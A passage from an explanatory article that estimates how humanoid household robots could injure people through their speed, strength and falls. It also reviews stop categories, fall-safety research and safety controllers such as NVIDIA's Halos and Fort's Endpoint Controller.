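| Tiangong Ultra | August 2026 | Racing machine | 11.6 | Average over 100 m |

The racing robots can also sustain their speed over longer distances than people can. At the 2026 games, the winning robots ran 400 m in 38.15 seconds (an average of 10.5 m/s) and 1,500 m in 2:21.64 (10.6 m/s), according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). The human record for 1,500 m is an average of 7.3 m/s.

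### How long a head start lasts

If a person has a lead of *d* metres and moves at v_p, a robot moving at v_r closes the gap in

t = d / (v_r − v_p),

and never closes it if the person is at least as fast. The table below assumes a lead of 5 m. The human speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration, since people of the same age differ widely.

| Person | Robot at 1.4 m/s (NEO walking) | Robot at 2.2 m/s (Tesla's 2021 plan) | Robot at 6.2 m/s (NEO running) |
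|---|---|---|---|
| With a walking frame, 0.5 m/s | 5.6 s | 2.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Older person walking slowly, 1 m/s | 12.5 s | 4.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Small child running, 2 m/s | Never | 25 s | 1.2 s |
| Fit adult running, 4 m/s | Never | Never | 2.3 s |

Musk's 5 mph limit therefore protects a fit adult, who could stay ahead indefinitely by running 100 m every 25 seconds, but it does very little for someone who can only walk. A limit that let everybody in the table escape would have to be below 0.5 m/s, and few customers would accept a robot that took ten seconds to cross a 5 m kitchen.

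The right-hand column is less alarming indoors, where a robot has little room to accelerate or turn. A robot that speeds up by 2 m/s every second needs 3.1 seconds and nearly 10 m to reach 6.2 m/s, and few living rooms are that long. It also has to slow down for corners. The tightest turn a runner can make has a radius of *v*²/*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is the sideways acceleration its feet can supply before they slip. If *a* is 4 m/s², a robot needs a radius of 9.6 m to turn at 6.2 m/s, but only 1 m at 2 m/s. To chase someone around a table, it would have to slow to a speed that an agile person can match.

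Braking is even harder. A Unitree prototype reached 12.66 m/s in August 2026, couldn't slow down and crashed into an electrical box, according to Entre Líneas' *Robot chino rompe el récord de Usain Bolt* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Tiangong Ultra hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, and Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, told reporters that stopping safely was among the more meaningful problems left. Poor braking also endangers anyone in the robot's path. In the two-mass model, a 30 kg robot that runs into someone's chest at 6.2 m/s hits with about 3,200 newtons, more than eleven times the limit for a brief blow.

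### Why lifting figures don't settle a struggle

1X says NEO can lift 154 lb (70 kg), carry 55 lb (25 kg) and hold 18 lb (8 kg) with an arm. Judging by the lifting figure, which is more than twice the robot's own weight, nobody could resist it, but judging by the arm figure, most people could.

The three differ because a lift close to the body uses the legs and trunk and keeps the load over the feet, where its weight helps the robot stay put. In a struggle, the load pulls sideways at arm's length and keeps changing direction. A nearly straight arm pushes very hard along its own length, but a person pushing sideways on the hand has the arm's full length as leverage against the shoulder.

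Floor friction also limits how hard a robot can push or drag horizontally. On an ordinary floor, the limit is about 0.6 times the robot's weight, however strong its motors are. That is about 180 N for a 30 kg robot and 530 N for a 90 kg robot. By the same estimate, a 75 kg adult can brace with about 440 N and a 20 kg six-year-old with about 120 N. A 30 kg robot therefore can't drag away an adult who is standing firmly, but it can drag the child. Both robots and people can exceed these limits by bracing against a wall or counter.

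Payload ratings can also understate how much force a robot can exert briefly, because makers choose them for repeated work. 1X's durability figures for its tendon drives include 100,000 cycles at three times the nominal load. If NEO's 18 lb arm rating corresponds to the nominal load, which 1X doesn't specify, the hand could hold about 80 N continuously and roughly 240 N briefly.

### Holding back an arm

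Das and Wang, in *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace*, measured how hard people could pull on a fixed handle in different positions. The strongest pulls were 400 N for men and, for women, 244 N standing and 222 N seated. These are best cases because they were measured at full reach above the shoulder, where few people would be holding a robot's arm.

Grip strength falls by about 35% between the ages of 35 and 75, according to *Population-specific equations of age-related maximum handgrip force*, a review of published measurements. If pulling strength declines at the same rate, a woman of 75 could pull with about 160 N. *A Qualitative Review of Balance and Strength Performance in Healthy Older Adults* reports that men with an average age of 67 had 45% less static strength than men of 27, and that their force rose 76% more slowly during the first 30 milliseconds. This slower rise matters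 when someone has to react to a robot arm that is already moving.

All of these people could hold NEO's arm back against its rated 80 N at the hand, and so could the 20 kg child if her shoes gripped the floor. At 240 N, the average man could still hold it back, the younger woman could roughly match it, and the older woman and the child could not stop it. A robot is much easier to stop by the wrist than by the elbow, because the shoulder motor pushes with twice as much force at the elbow, halfway along the arm, as it does at the hand.

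This margin depends on one design choice, the arm's strength, and customers would like stronger arms. With the same threefold reserve, an arm rated for 20 kg would hold about 200 N continuously and 600 N in a burst, which is more than anyone managed in Das and Wang's measurements. Legs are already harder to hold. Chen and colleagues measured a torque limit of 60 newton metres at the knee of the Booster T1, a small robot. With a 30 cm lower leg, that gives 200 N at the ankle.

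The comparisons above set people's pulling strength on a handle against a manufacturer's specifications. None of the experiments described in this section had people struggle against a humanoid. EngineAI released footage of its T800 in physical contact with the company's chief executive, but Fox News reported that this was to answer accusations that its videos were computer-generated, and the demonstration gives no measurement of either side's strength. A proper test would have adults of different ages try to break free from a powered robot, and record who succeeded and how long it took.

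### Breaking a grip

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) lists a force of up to 45 N at each fingertip and a peak torque of 3.5 newton metres at the base of the thumb. As a rough estimate, four fingers closing on a forearm would squeeze with about 180 N, slightly over the 160 N that ISO's specification allows for a sustained squeeze there. *Relationship of Body Composition with the Strength and Functional Capacity* reports higher average grip strength even in people over 70, at about 230 N (23 kg) for women and 350 N (36 kg) for men.

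The first of two ways out of such a grip is to pull the arm straight through it. The fingers press on one side of the forearm and the palm on the other, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5 the hand resists with about 2 × 0.5 × 180 = 180 N. The average man or younger woman could pull free, but the woman of 75 might not. A 20 kg child would slide across the floor towards the robot before her arm slipped out.

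The second is to attack the thumb. If its tip is 7 cm from the base joint, a torque of 3.5 newton metres holds it closed with only 50 N, so a person who twists towards the gap between thumb and fingers has much less force to overcome. A child could use both hands for this. *NBSIR 73-156*, a 1973 American report on children's strength, found that squeezing with two hands gave markedly more force than squeezing with one, though less than double. But a frightened child is unlikely to know to target the thumb.

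NEO's fingers are also easy to push open, because 1X drives them through low gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. In the company's footage, they give way when someone slaps them or hits them with a hammer. 1X says ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 are common in other robot hands. Someone caught in a hand like that has to overcome the gears' friction as well as the motor, and cutting the power may leave the fingers closed. Two robots with the same listed grip force can therefore differ in how hard their fingers are to push open.

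### Pushing it over

A shove changes the robot's momentum by the force times its duration, measured in newton seconds (N·s). A push of 250 N for a fifth of a second gives 50 N·s. A robot of mass *m* that takes the whole shove starts to move at v = 50/m.

To stay up, it usually has to step. In the weight-on-a-stick model, the weight comes to rest exactly above the new foot if that foot lands a distance

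x = v √(h/g)

ahead of it. At that distance the energy of the movement, ½v², equals ½(g/h)x², the energy the weight needs to climb to the top of the stick. With a shorter step the robot topples past its foot. Engineers call the target the capture point.

For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, √(h/g) is 0.30 seconds. The 50 N·s shove sets a 30 kg robot moving at 1.67 m/s, so it needs a step of about 0.5 m to recover. A 90 kg robot moves at 0.56 m/s and needs only 0.17 m, a step it can almost avoid by pressing down with its toes. The step also has to come quickly, because if the feet don't resist, the required distance grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, the light robot needs a step of about 1.4 m. A light robot therefore needs much better reflexes than a heavy one to stay upright after the same shove.

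Humanoid robots are gaining the reflexes to stay up when pushed. Chen and colleagues trained the Booster T1 in simulation with random pushes, then released a 10 kg ball from 1.3 m up so that it struck the real robot. They estimate the blows at up to about 50 N·s, and the robot stayed up in the recoveries they show. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated 35 kg Unitree G1 recovered every time from pushes of up to 100 N lasting a tenth of a second, which is only 10 N·s, and more than 68% of the time at 250 to 300 N. *ADP* (2026) tested simulated pushes of 99 N·s, enough to change a 33 kg robot's speed by 3 m/s, and its training method cut average recovery time by 48% compared with an established method.

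The direction and timing of a push can matter as much as its size. The robot in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) withstood a forward push of 245 N for 0.12 seconds while walking slowly. It withstood 175 N from one side but only 80 N from the other, because the 80 N push came at a point in the stride when it drove the body away from the foot on the ground. Someone who shoves a walking robot sideways at the right moment may need less than half the force, though few people could time the shove deliberately.

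A nearby wall helps a humanoid recover from a shove. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) describes a robot that puts out a hand to brace itself. In the configurations the paper lists, the strongest shove the robot could withstand ranged from 15.6 to 42.3 N·s. When the robot stood near a wall and a tilted surface, better planning of these contacts reduced its average recovery time by 57%. Most rooms in a home have a wall or a counter within reach, so tests in an open laboratory may overstate how easily a robot falls at home.

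A humanoid that falls may soon get up again. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated trials in which Unitree's H1-2 started from varied positions. The robot got up in 93.4% of them, taking 5 seconds on average. In most of the failures, its limbs got stuck against something. In 5 seconds, an adult running at 4 m/s gets 20 m away and is probably out of the house. Someone walking at 1 m/s gets only 5 m away, and a robot moving at 2.2 m/s closes that gap in about 4 seconds.

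Better balance can't fully make up for low weight, though. The feet of a 30 kg robot can resist a push of about 180 N, so an adult who keeps pushing with 250 N can move it backwards, even out through a door, whatever its controller does. A 90 kg robot can hold its ground against the same push. Because low weight is a hardware limit, NEO's 30 kg gives real and lasting protection to an adult who resists by pushing. It gives almost none to a small child, who weighs less than the robot.

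### Disabling it

Breaking a humanoid by hand looks harder than the other three. 1X covers NEO's joints and rates its body as splash-proof and its hands as submersible, so a jug of water is unlikely to stop it. Its soft construction makes collisions gentler for people but also protects the robot from their blows.

Attacking a humanoid's head may not stop it, since Unitree's H1 ran at 10 m/s without one. Balance often doesn't depend on cameras either. The policy that Chen and colleagues trained receives joint positions, joint speeds, body rotation and the direction of gravity, but no images. Throwing a blanket over a robot like that might stop it from finding someone, but the robot would stay standing and could keep hold of anything in its hand. Cutting its power is better if the person can reach a switch, though a robot that relies on active balance may then fall.

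### What still favours people

Most humanoids are much clumsier than the racing results suggest. In an early press test described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a headset controlled it throughout. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part. A robot on a straight, empty track doesn't have to decide where to put each foot, as it would in a hallway with toys on the floor. Closed doors also still delay many robots. These limits are technical, and such limits can shrink quickly. Most entrants failed to finish a half marathon in 2025, but a year later a robot ran the same race faster than the human record.

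Limited battery life probably does little to help a person escape a humanoid. Every chase in the table above either ends within half a minute or never ends, and Lightning ran for 50 minutes. NEO's battery stores 842 watt-hours and lasts four hours by 1X's figures, an average of about 210 watts, though running would drain it much faster.

Help from other people makes more of a difference. A man and a woman pulling together could exert more than 600 N in Das and Wang's best position, well above NEO's estimated burst of 240 N. Factory workers usually have colleagues nearby, but household robots appeal partly to older people who live alone, who have the least strength and nobody else at home to help.

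Makers can also choose to keep their robots slow. Household chores rarely require running, so 1X could limit NEO to its 1.4 m/s walking speed indoors without making it much less useful. Nearly every healthy adult could then get away from it, as long as the limit stayed in place. It could still catch a person with a walking frame and a 5 m lead in less than six seconds.

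## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

People who can't outrun or overpower a robot may still be able to switch it off. This usually works with a factory arm. When the power is cut, springs clamp brakes onto the joints and the arm stays where it is, with the floor carrying its weight. It might keep hold of someone it has trapped, but it won't hit anyone else. Having no power is the arm's safe state, the condition in which it should harm nobody.

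A humanoid that relies on active balance falls when its power is cut. If the legs fold freely, the hips can drop 0.9 m in as little as 0.43 seconds. If the joints are stiff enough to keep the body straight, the robot topples more slowly. Starting 1 cm off balance, it takes about 1.4 seconds to lean 30 degrees.

Brakes that lock the joints would help only a robot that is standing still, and only a little. With its joints locked, a humanoid is a rigid body on two small feet. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m up and 10 cm behind its toes, a forward push at that height will tip it over if the force is more than a ninth of the robot's weight. That is 33 N for a 30 kg robot and 98 N for a 90 kg robot. If the brakes lock mid-stride, the robot may topple without any push.

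### Three kinds of stop

Machinery standards divide stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes it at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then removes the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. A category 2 stop halts the machine and leaves the power on.

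| The robot is | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | It collapses or topples | It has to sit or kneel before the power goes | It stands still and keeps balancing |
| Walking | It falls, usually in the direction of travel | It has to brake, then sit or kneel | It brakes, then keeps balancing |
| Carrying a load | It falls with the load or drops it | It has to put the load down or lower it safely | It keeps holding the load |

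Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, has a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop gently without falling over. But a robot that has stopped walking still needs its motors to stand, so a category 1 stop only delays the fall unless the robot is sitting, kneeling or leaning on something when the power is cut.

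A category 2 stop keeps the robot from falling as long as everything it needs to balance still works, including the battery, sensors, controller and leg motors. A fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot also remains powered, so someone whose arm is caught in its hand has to trust that it won't move again.

Loads make all three stops harder. A 20 kg box held 40 cm in front of the body moves the combined centre of mass forward by 7 cm on a 90 kg robot and by 16 cm on a 30 kg robot. The light robot has to lean back to carry the box, and if its hands lose power and drop the box, nothing counterbalances the lean. The falling box is also a hazard, since it lands with almost 200 joules of energy from a height of 1 m.

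According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop in its early deployments. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with that controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added the category 1 stop and a handheld control unit for the customer's staff. Even then, it didn't consider people near Digit safe enough, and it kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

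### The energy of a fall

A robot of mass *m* whose centre of mass drops by a height *h* releases

E = mgh.

A 30 kg robot falling from 0.9 m releases 265 joules (30 × 9.81 × 0.9), and a 90 kg robot releases 795 joules. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, so it would release about 1,140 joules from the same height. These are slight overestimates because a robot's centre of mass is still above the floor when the robot is lying down.

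A light robot releases 265 joules as it falls to the floor, about 165 times the 1.6 joules that a chest absorbs at ISO's limit for a brief blow. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.6 joules counts only energy that goes into the person. The floor and the robot's own frame may absorb most of the 265 joules, and someone standing close may be hit early in the fall, when the robot has released very little energy. ISO also set its limits at pain or minor injury, so exceeding one many times over doesn't tell us how badly a person would be hurt.

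To compare the robots fairly, we have to specify a contact. Suppose each robot topples like a uniform rod 1.8 m long, pivoting at its feet. By the time it leans 30 degrees, its head has moved 0.9 m sideways and is level with an adult's face. It has released only 13% of its potential energy, which is 35 joules for the 30 kg robot and 106 joules for the 90 kg one. Both heads are moving at 2.7 m/s. The effective mass at the end of such a rod is a third of its total mass, or 10 kg and 30 kg here. With these values, the two-mass model gives a peak force on the face of about 1,270 N for the light robot and 1,430 N for the heavy one.

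Both forces are about twenty times ISO's limit for the face, and simulations by Haddadin and colleagues suggest that even slower blows from a heavy robot can break facial bones. Tripling the robot's weight adds only 12% to the force, so making the robot lighter does little to reduce the force of the first blow to a standing person.

Low weight helps much more when the person is on the floor. If the struck part can't move, the peak force grows with the square root of the robot's mass, so a 90 kg robot hits 1.7 times as hard as a 30 kg one. If half of the robot's weight then stays on the person's chest, the 30 kg robot presses with about 150 N, just over ISO's limit of 140 N for a sustained squeeze. The 90 kg robot presses with 440 N, and an older person might not be able to get out from under it.

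### Brooks's three-metre rule

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks two-legged robots are dangerous for reasons beyond their weight. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he advises people to stay at least 3 m away from any walking full-size humanoid.

He says people walk on springy legs that need little active control, while today's humanoids are stiff and correct each wobble with powerful motors that put a lot of energy into the body. If the correction works, the legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs are moving fast with nothing to push against, and they may hit whoever is nearby.

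A rough estimate suggests that this energy matters, though Brooks doesn't quantify it. Two leg motors that each deliver 500 watts for a fifth of a second add 200 joules, not far below what a 30 kg robot releases by falling.

A reader asked Brooks why the robot couldn't just cut its motors once it detected a fall. Brooks replied that by then the limbs already have their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you", and switching off the motors doesn't remove it. Pressing an emergency stop when the robot is already stumbling has the same problem.

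Brooks points out that if every length in a robot grows by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³. He says the same acceleration then takes *s*³ times as much energy, so a robot twice as tall needs eight times as much. Many people have felt safe standing next to a half-size humanoid, and they may underestimate how much more dangerous a full-size one is.

Brooks is right that scaling up a robot by a factor of *s*, with the same materials, multiplies its mass by *s*³, but by his own assumptions he understates the growth in energy and therefore the danger. By *F* = *ma*, the same acceleration takes *s*³ times as much force. Energy is force times distance, and the distances also grow by *s*, so the energy grows by *s*⁴. The fall energy *mgh* follows the same rule, since both *m* and *h* increase. Doubling a robot's size therefore multiplies the energy by 16, and making it 50% bigger multiplies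 it by about 5, compared with Brooks's 3.4. His *s*³ would be right for energy only if the larger robot moved its limbs at the same speed as the small one.

But real robots aren't scaled copies of each other. Enlarging the 30 kg NEO to Digit 5's height would give a robot of about 38 kg, less than a third of Digit 5's weight. Most of the difference comes from what their makers built them to do, and Agility built Digit 5 to lift 50 lb (23 kg) repeatedly. Brooks also correctly notes that limb strength grows only with *s*², so larger robots need proportionally thicker legs, though a maker can partly avoid this with lighter materials or a smaller payload. The scaling law is still a good reason not to judge a large robot by a small one, but it predicts poorly how dangerous a particular large robot is.

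The 3 m distance looks reasonable for a robot at walking pace. A robot 1.8 m tall that falls without bending reaches 1.8 m from its feet, or more with its arms raised, and it may stumble a step or two first. The distance is too short for a running robot. If NEO fell at its claimed top speed of 6.2 m/s, it could slide more than 3 m across an ordinary floor. People also can't keep 3 m away from a robot that is handing them a cup of tea. Brooks expects that nobody will certify two-legged robots for spaces shared with people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk.

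### Folding, kneeling and rolling

Makers address this in several ways. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot called 4NE1 that weighs 176 lb (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, said in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

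Folding downwards keeps most of the fall within a small area around the feet, but the energy is still about 700 joules for an 80 kg robot. Someone a metre away would probably be fine, but a toddler holding on to the robot's leg would not. The robot also needs working motors to control how it folds, so the method suits a failed knee better than a dead battery. Reger's description doesn't include test results.

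Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers, to get down before anything goes wrong. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and it stops or sits down when needed to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Digit 5 has knee pads and can sit with its motors off, so that workers can approach it more safely, according to Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026).

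Sitting down fixes the main flaw in a category 1 stop, because a seated robot stays put when its power is cut. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, presents this as an alternative to a simple switch that shuts the robot off and forces someone to restart it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

Kneeling only works if the robot has enough warning. If Digit 5 took 1.5 seconds to brake and kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s would cover 2.1 m. The robot would have to recognise people from further away than that, which may not be possible at a blind corner. It also needs working legs to kneel. If the power fails while Digit 5 is standing next to someone, the 129 kg robot will fall with that person beside it. Agility plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027, so nobody outside the company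 knows much yet about how reliably it kneels.

Other makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that they "will not fall". That is slightly overstated, since a long arm with a heavy load can tip a wheeled robot too. But a wheeled robot with a low centre of mass stays upright without power. If the centre of mass is 40 cm up and 30 cm from the edge of the base, the robot has to tilt by 37 degrees before it falls over. Wheels prevent the robot from using stairs, but with brakes on them, cutting the power is safe again, as it is for the factory arm.

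The remaining option is to make the robot lighter. A 30 kg robot releases about a quarter of Digit 5's energy when it falls, and its low weight still helps when the power fails. But the 1,270 N blow to the face in the earlier example came from a robot of this weight, so a light robot still needs padding around its head and shoulders.

### Experiments on falling

Researchers have run many experiments on humanoid falls, mostly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that predicts when a Unitree G1 is about to fall and moves it into a position that minimises hardware damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall. Letting it collapse with no motor torque, as a category 0 stop does, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

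A fall that is gentler on the robot may also be gentler on a bystander, because the limbs hit things more slowly. But it may also be more dangerous to the bystander, because a controller that twists the robot to land on its knees will do so even if a child is standing there, unless its designers have designed it to detect people.

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence of how a fall affects a robot's surroundings. The researchers, several of whom work for EngineAI, covered the company's 42 kg PM01 humanoid with pads that are soft in normal use but stiffen on impact. When they pushed the robot over onto a film that records pressure, the pads lowered the highest pressure under its torso from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals.

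They also had the robot's arm hit a punching bag. The highest pressure on the bag fell from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, and the area above 2.5 megapascals shrank from 3.7 to 1.0 cm². The new peak, equal to 800 N/cm², is still above 600 N/cm², the highest pressure ISO allows anywhere on the body in a brief blow. This comparison is rough because a punching bag isn't a person and the peak covered only a small spot. Dropping the padded robot onto standing and lying crash-test dummies would give a much better idea of the injuries.

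*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) studied when an emergency stop makes a robot fall. According to the paper, most humanoids respond to a stop command by setting their target speed to zero and leaving the walking controller to slow them down. The team trained a separate stopping policy for the Unitree G1 and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. The policy brought the robot to a stable stand 96.4% of the time. At speeds below 2 m/s, the success rate stayed above 94%, but it dropped off at around 2 to 3 m/s.

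They also trained two networks to estimate, 50 times a second, whether a stop would succeed. If either network's recent estimates look bad, the robot stops trying to stand and sinks to the ground with its joints resisting the movement. In a test of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall if the robot had always tried to stay up. The rule caught all but 31 of these.

It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. With the rule, the robot goes down in 2,288 stops, or 14%, compared with 5% without it. That could still be better for the robot, because sinking is probably gentler than a failed attempt to stand. For a person next to it, the rule is better only if sinking is about a third as harmful as a failed attempt, which Long and colleagues didn't measure.

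They then made 150 attempts on a real G1, using five different movements. On the hardest, the robot failed to stop in 28 of 30 attempts, as the networks had predicted. On the other four, it failed in 6 of 120. Even that rate, one in twenty, is far too high for a stop that people rely on. The team hadn't recorded the robot's posture and inferred these failures from the networks' readings, so the counts are approximate.

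### Who can reach the button

Digit 5 has an emergency stop button on its back. A colleague standing behind the robot can reach it, but someone it has pinned against a shelf probably can't. Anyone who presses it has to be within arm's length of a 129 kg robot, and could be hit if it then falls.

A wireless control unit lets people press stop from a safe distance, provided they have it with them. In a factory, a supervisor can carry one. At home, it is likely to be in a drawer or with a child who is using it to make the robot sit down. Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the signal drops out. If it carries on, the button may fail when someone needs it. If it stops, a weak connection can make it fall, as happened with Digit's external controller. A stop button in a phone app also depends on the software working.

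Human reactions then take up most of the stopping time. A robot that can brake at 4 m/s² without slipping stops from 1.4 m/s in 0.35 seconds, over 25 cm. If someone needs a second to notice the problem and press the button, the robot travels another 1.4 m before it starts braking. At 6.2 m/s, the total stopping distance is 11 m. Automatic stops are much quicker because they don't wait for a person to react, but they depend on the robot recognising the danger.

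### Rarer falls of heavier robots

Better balance prevents some falls, but not those caused by a battery disconnecting or motor electronics failing. How often those happen depends on how reliable the electrical parts are. Suppose a humanoid loses power while standing once every 10,000 hours. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, so they would have had six or seven such falls, all behind barriers. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 robots working eight hours a day among people would have 16 falls a day.

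Better balance may also lead makers to build heavier robots. Digit 5 lifts about 40% more than Digit 4 and will work without the barriers that Digit 4 needed. These changes make sense for customers, but a fall is more dangerous when the robot is heavier and people are closer to it. People are also unlikely to keep 3 m away from a robot they have never seen fall.

Stairs are the hardest case because they leave a robot little room to kneel or fold up. A 90 kg robot that loses power at the top of a 2.5 m flight can release another 2,200 joules as it falls to the bottom, nearly three times the energy of a fall on a level floor. Anyone below it on the stairs has almost no room to get out of the way.

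## Limits set in software

Several of the protections described so far depend on limits set in the robot's software. NEO's hands are safe near a face only if a limit keeps them far below 8 m/s, and most adults can get away from it only if a setting limits it to walking. Such caps are easy to add and can protect people almost as well as a weaker motor would, provided they are still in force when someone needs them.

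### Between the policy and the motor

In a typical humanoid, a learned policy outputs a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second. A faster program, often running 1,000 times a second, compares each target with the joint's actual angle and calculates the torque needed to move the joint toward the target. The drive electronics then supply the motor with the current needed to produce that torque.

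A maker can set a limit at any of these stages, but it is weakest in the policy itself. Engineers can penalise fast movement near people during training, or give an AI model a written rule such as "never carry hot drinks past a child". The robot will then usually behave as intended, but an inspector has no explicit limit to check.

Clipping the output is a much firmer limit. If the calculated torque is 90 newton metres and the cap is 40, the clipping program sends 40 to the motor, whatever the reason for the 90. However, that program often runs on the same computer as the policy, so a crash, a bad update or an intruder can affect both.

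The strongest arrangement is a separate safety-rated controller with its own processor, power supply and sensor connections. It runs a short program that reads joint speed and torque and slows or cuts the motors if either exceeds its cap. It needs no information about what the robot is doing or why.

The main advantage of a separate controller is that engineers can verify it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Engineers can meet this requirement by analysing how each part of a small circuit might fail, duplicating the important parts and checking them constantly.

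They can't analyse a large learned policy that way, so they would have to rely on testing. If a system runs for *N* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. Demonstrating SIL 3 this way would take 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 20,000 robots working eight hours a day would take about six months to reach that total, and the count would start again whenever the maker retrained the policy.

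The same fleet would run for 58 million hours a year, so even at SIL 3, the function could fail about six times a year if it failed at the highest rate SIL 3 allows. Each failure would leave one robot without its cap, which would hurt someone only if the robot then moved too fast or with too much force near them.

A separate controller can also enforce only what it can measure, so some kinds of cap suit it much better than others.

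| Cap on | What the controller has to know | Can a simple separate controller enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | The current in each motor | Yes |
| Speed | How fast each joint turns and how fast the body moves | Mostly |
| Area | Where the robot is | Only with reliable positioning |
| Task | What the robot is holding and doing, and to whom | Hardly, because recognising a knife or a child takes AI |

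### The systems from NVIDIA and Fort

In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system for humanoids and other robots. According to NVIDIA, the main chip contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. Software also checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar lighting, which could make the AI's view of the room unreliable. When it detects one of these problems, the system falls back on the robot's ordinary onboard safety functions.

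The program on the safety island can slow or stop the robot. It can also temporarily mute the robot's onboard limits when cameras mounted around the workplace show that the area is clear. NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift that crawls or stops while loading a trailer because its own sensors misidentify the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles. The system mutes those sensors' safety function when nobody is in the loading area and restores it when a worker steps in. This makes sense for a busy warehouse, but if the cameras fail to detect the worker, the forklift's normal protection stays off while that person is nearby.

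Amit Goel of NVIDIA told the Wall Street Journal that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" have to communicate often. This communication helps the robot keep working when conditions are safe, but it also makes the two harder to keep separate, because an error could pass through any connection between them.

Independent bodies have confirmed only part of this so far. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement (2026), the German testing company TÜV SÜD had inspected the chip and core software against a safety standard for cars. TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robotics hardware and software to see whether they were ready for certification, and had inspected the forklift example only as a safety concept. Agility, the first humanoid maker to adopt parts of Halos, planned to have Digit inspected at a laboratory run by NVIDIA before an outside body gave final certification. The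 US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory, which gives its inspections some weight, although NVIDIA is also Agility's supplier.

NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", meaning a maker can use it in a SIL 3 function. The rating doesn't cover the whole robot. The safety protocol on NVIDIA's sensor link, for instance, meets SIL 2, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures. A cap that depended on a single camera connected this way couldn't be rated SIL 3, however good the processor was.

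Fort Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, has an independent certificate for a narrower product. Its Endpoint Controller connects to buttons, fire alarms or light curtains (beams that detect someone crossing them) and wirelessly signals one machine or a whole fleet to stop. The certification company exida rated it SIL 3, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *FORT Robotics Endpoint Controller for Wireless Safety and Control of Machines* (2023). Fort also claims a tamper-proof design and secure firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. The certificate is good evidence that the stop signal will work, but the robot's maker determines how a humanoid responds to it, including whether it falls over.

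Fort has since moved towards more complicated decisions. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, told the Journal that its systems can tell a robot where a person is and in what pose, and that the robot must be able to trust that information. FORT Robotics' *FORT Extends Trust Layer by adding Outside-In Safety with NVIDIA Halos* (2026) says that in June 2026 Fort planned to demonstrate an application based on NVIDIA's external cameras at a trade show. The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026) says the two companies designed the application to raise productivity as well as safety. The 2023 certificate for a wireless stop device doesn't cover this newer use of AI.

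### One command through the chain

Suppose a robot's maker has capped its hand speed at 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m, and someone asks the robot for a mug of tea.

The robot first has to detect the person. If its cameras miss a child behind a chair, the speed cap won't apply, even if every later stage works. A cap that always applied would avoid this problem but make the robot slow even in an empty house.

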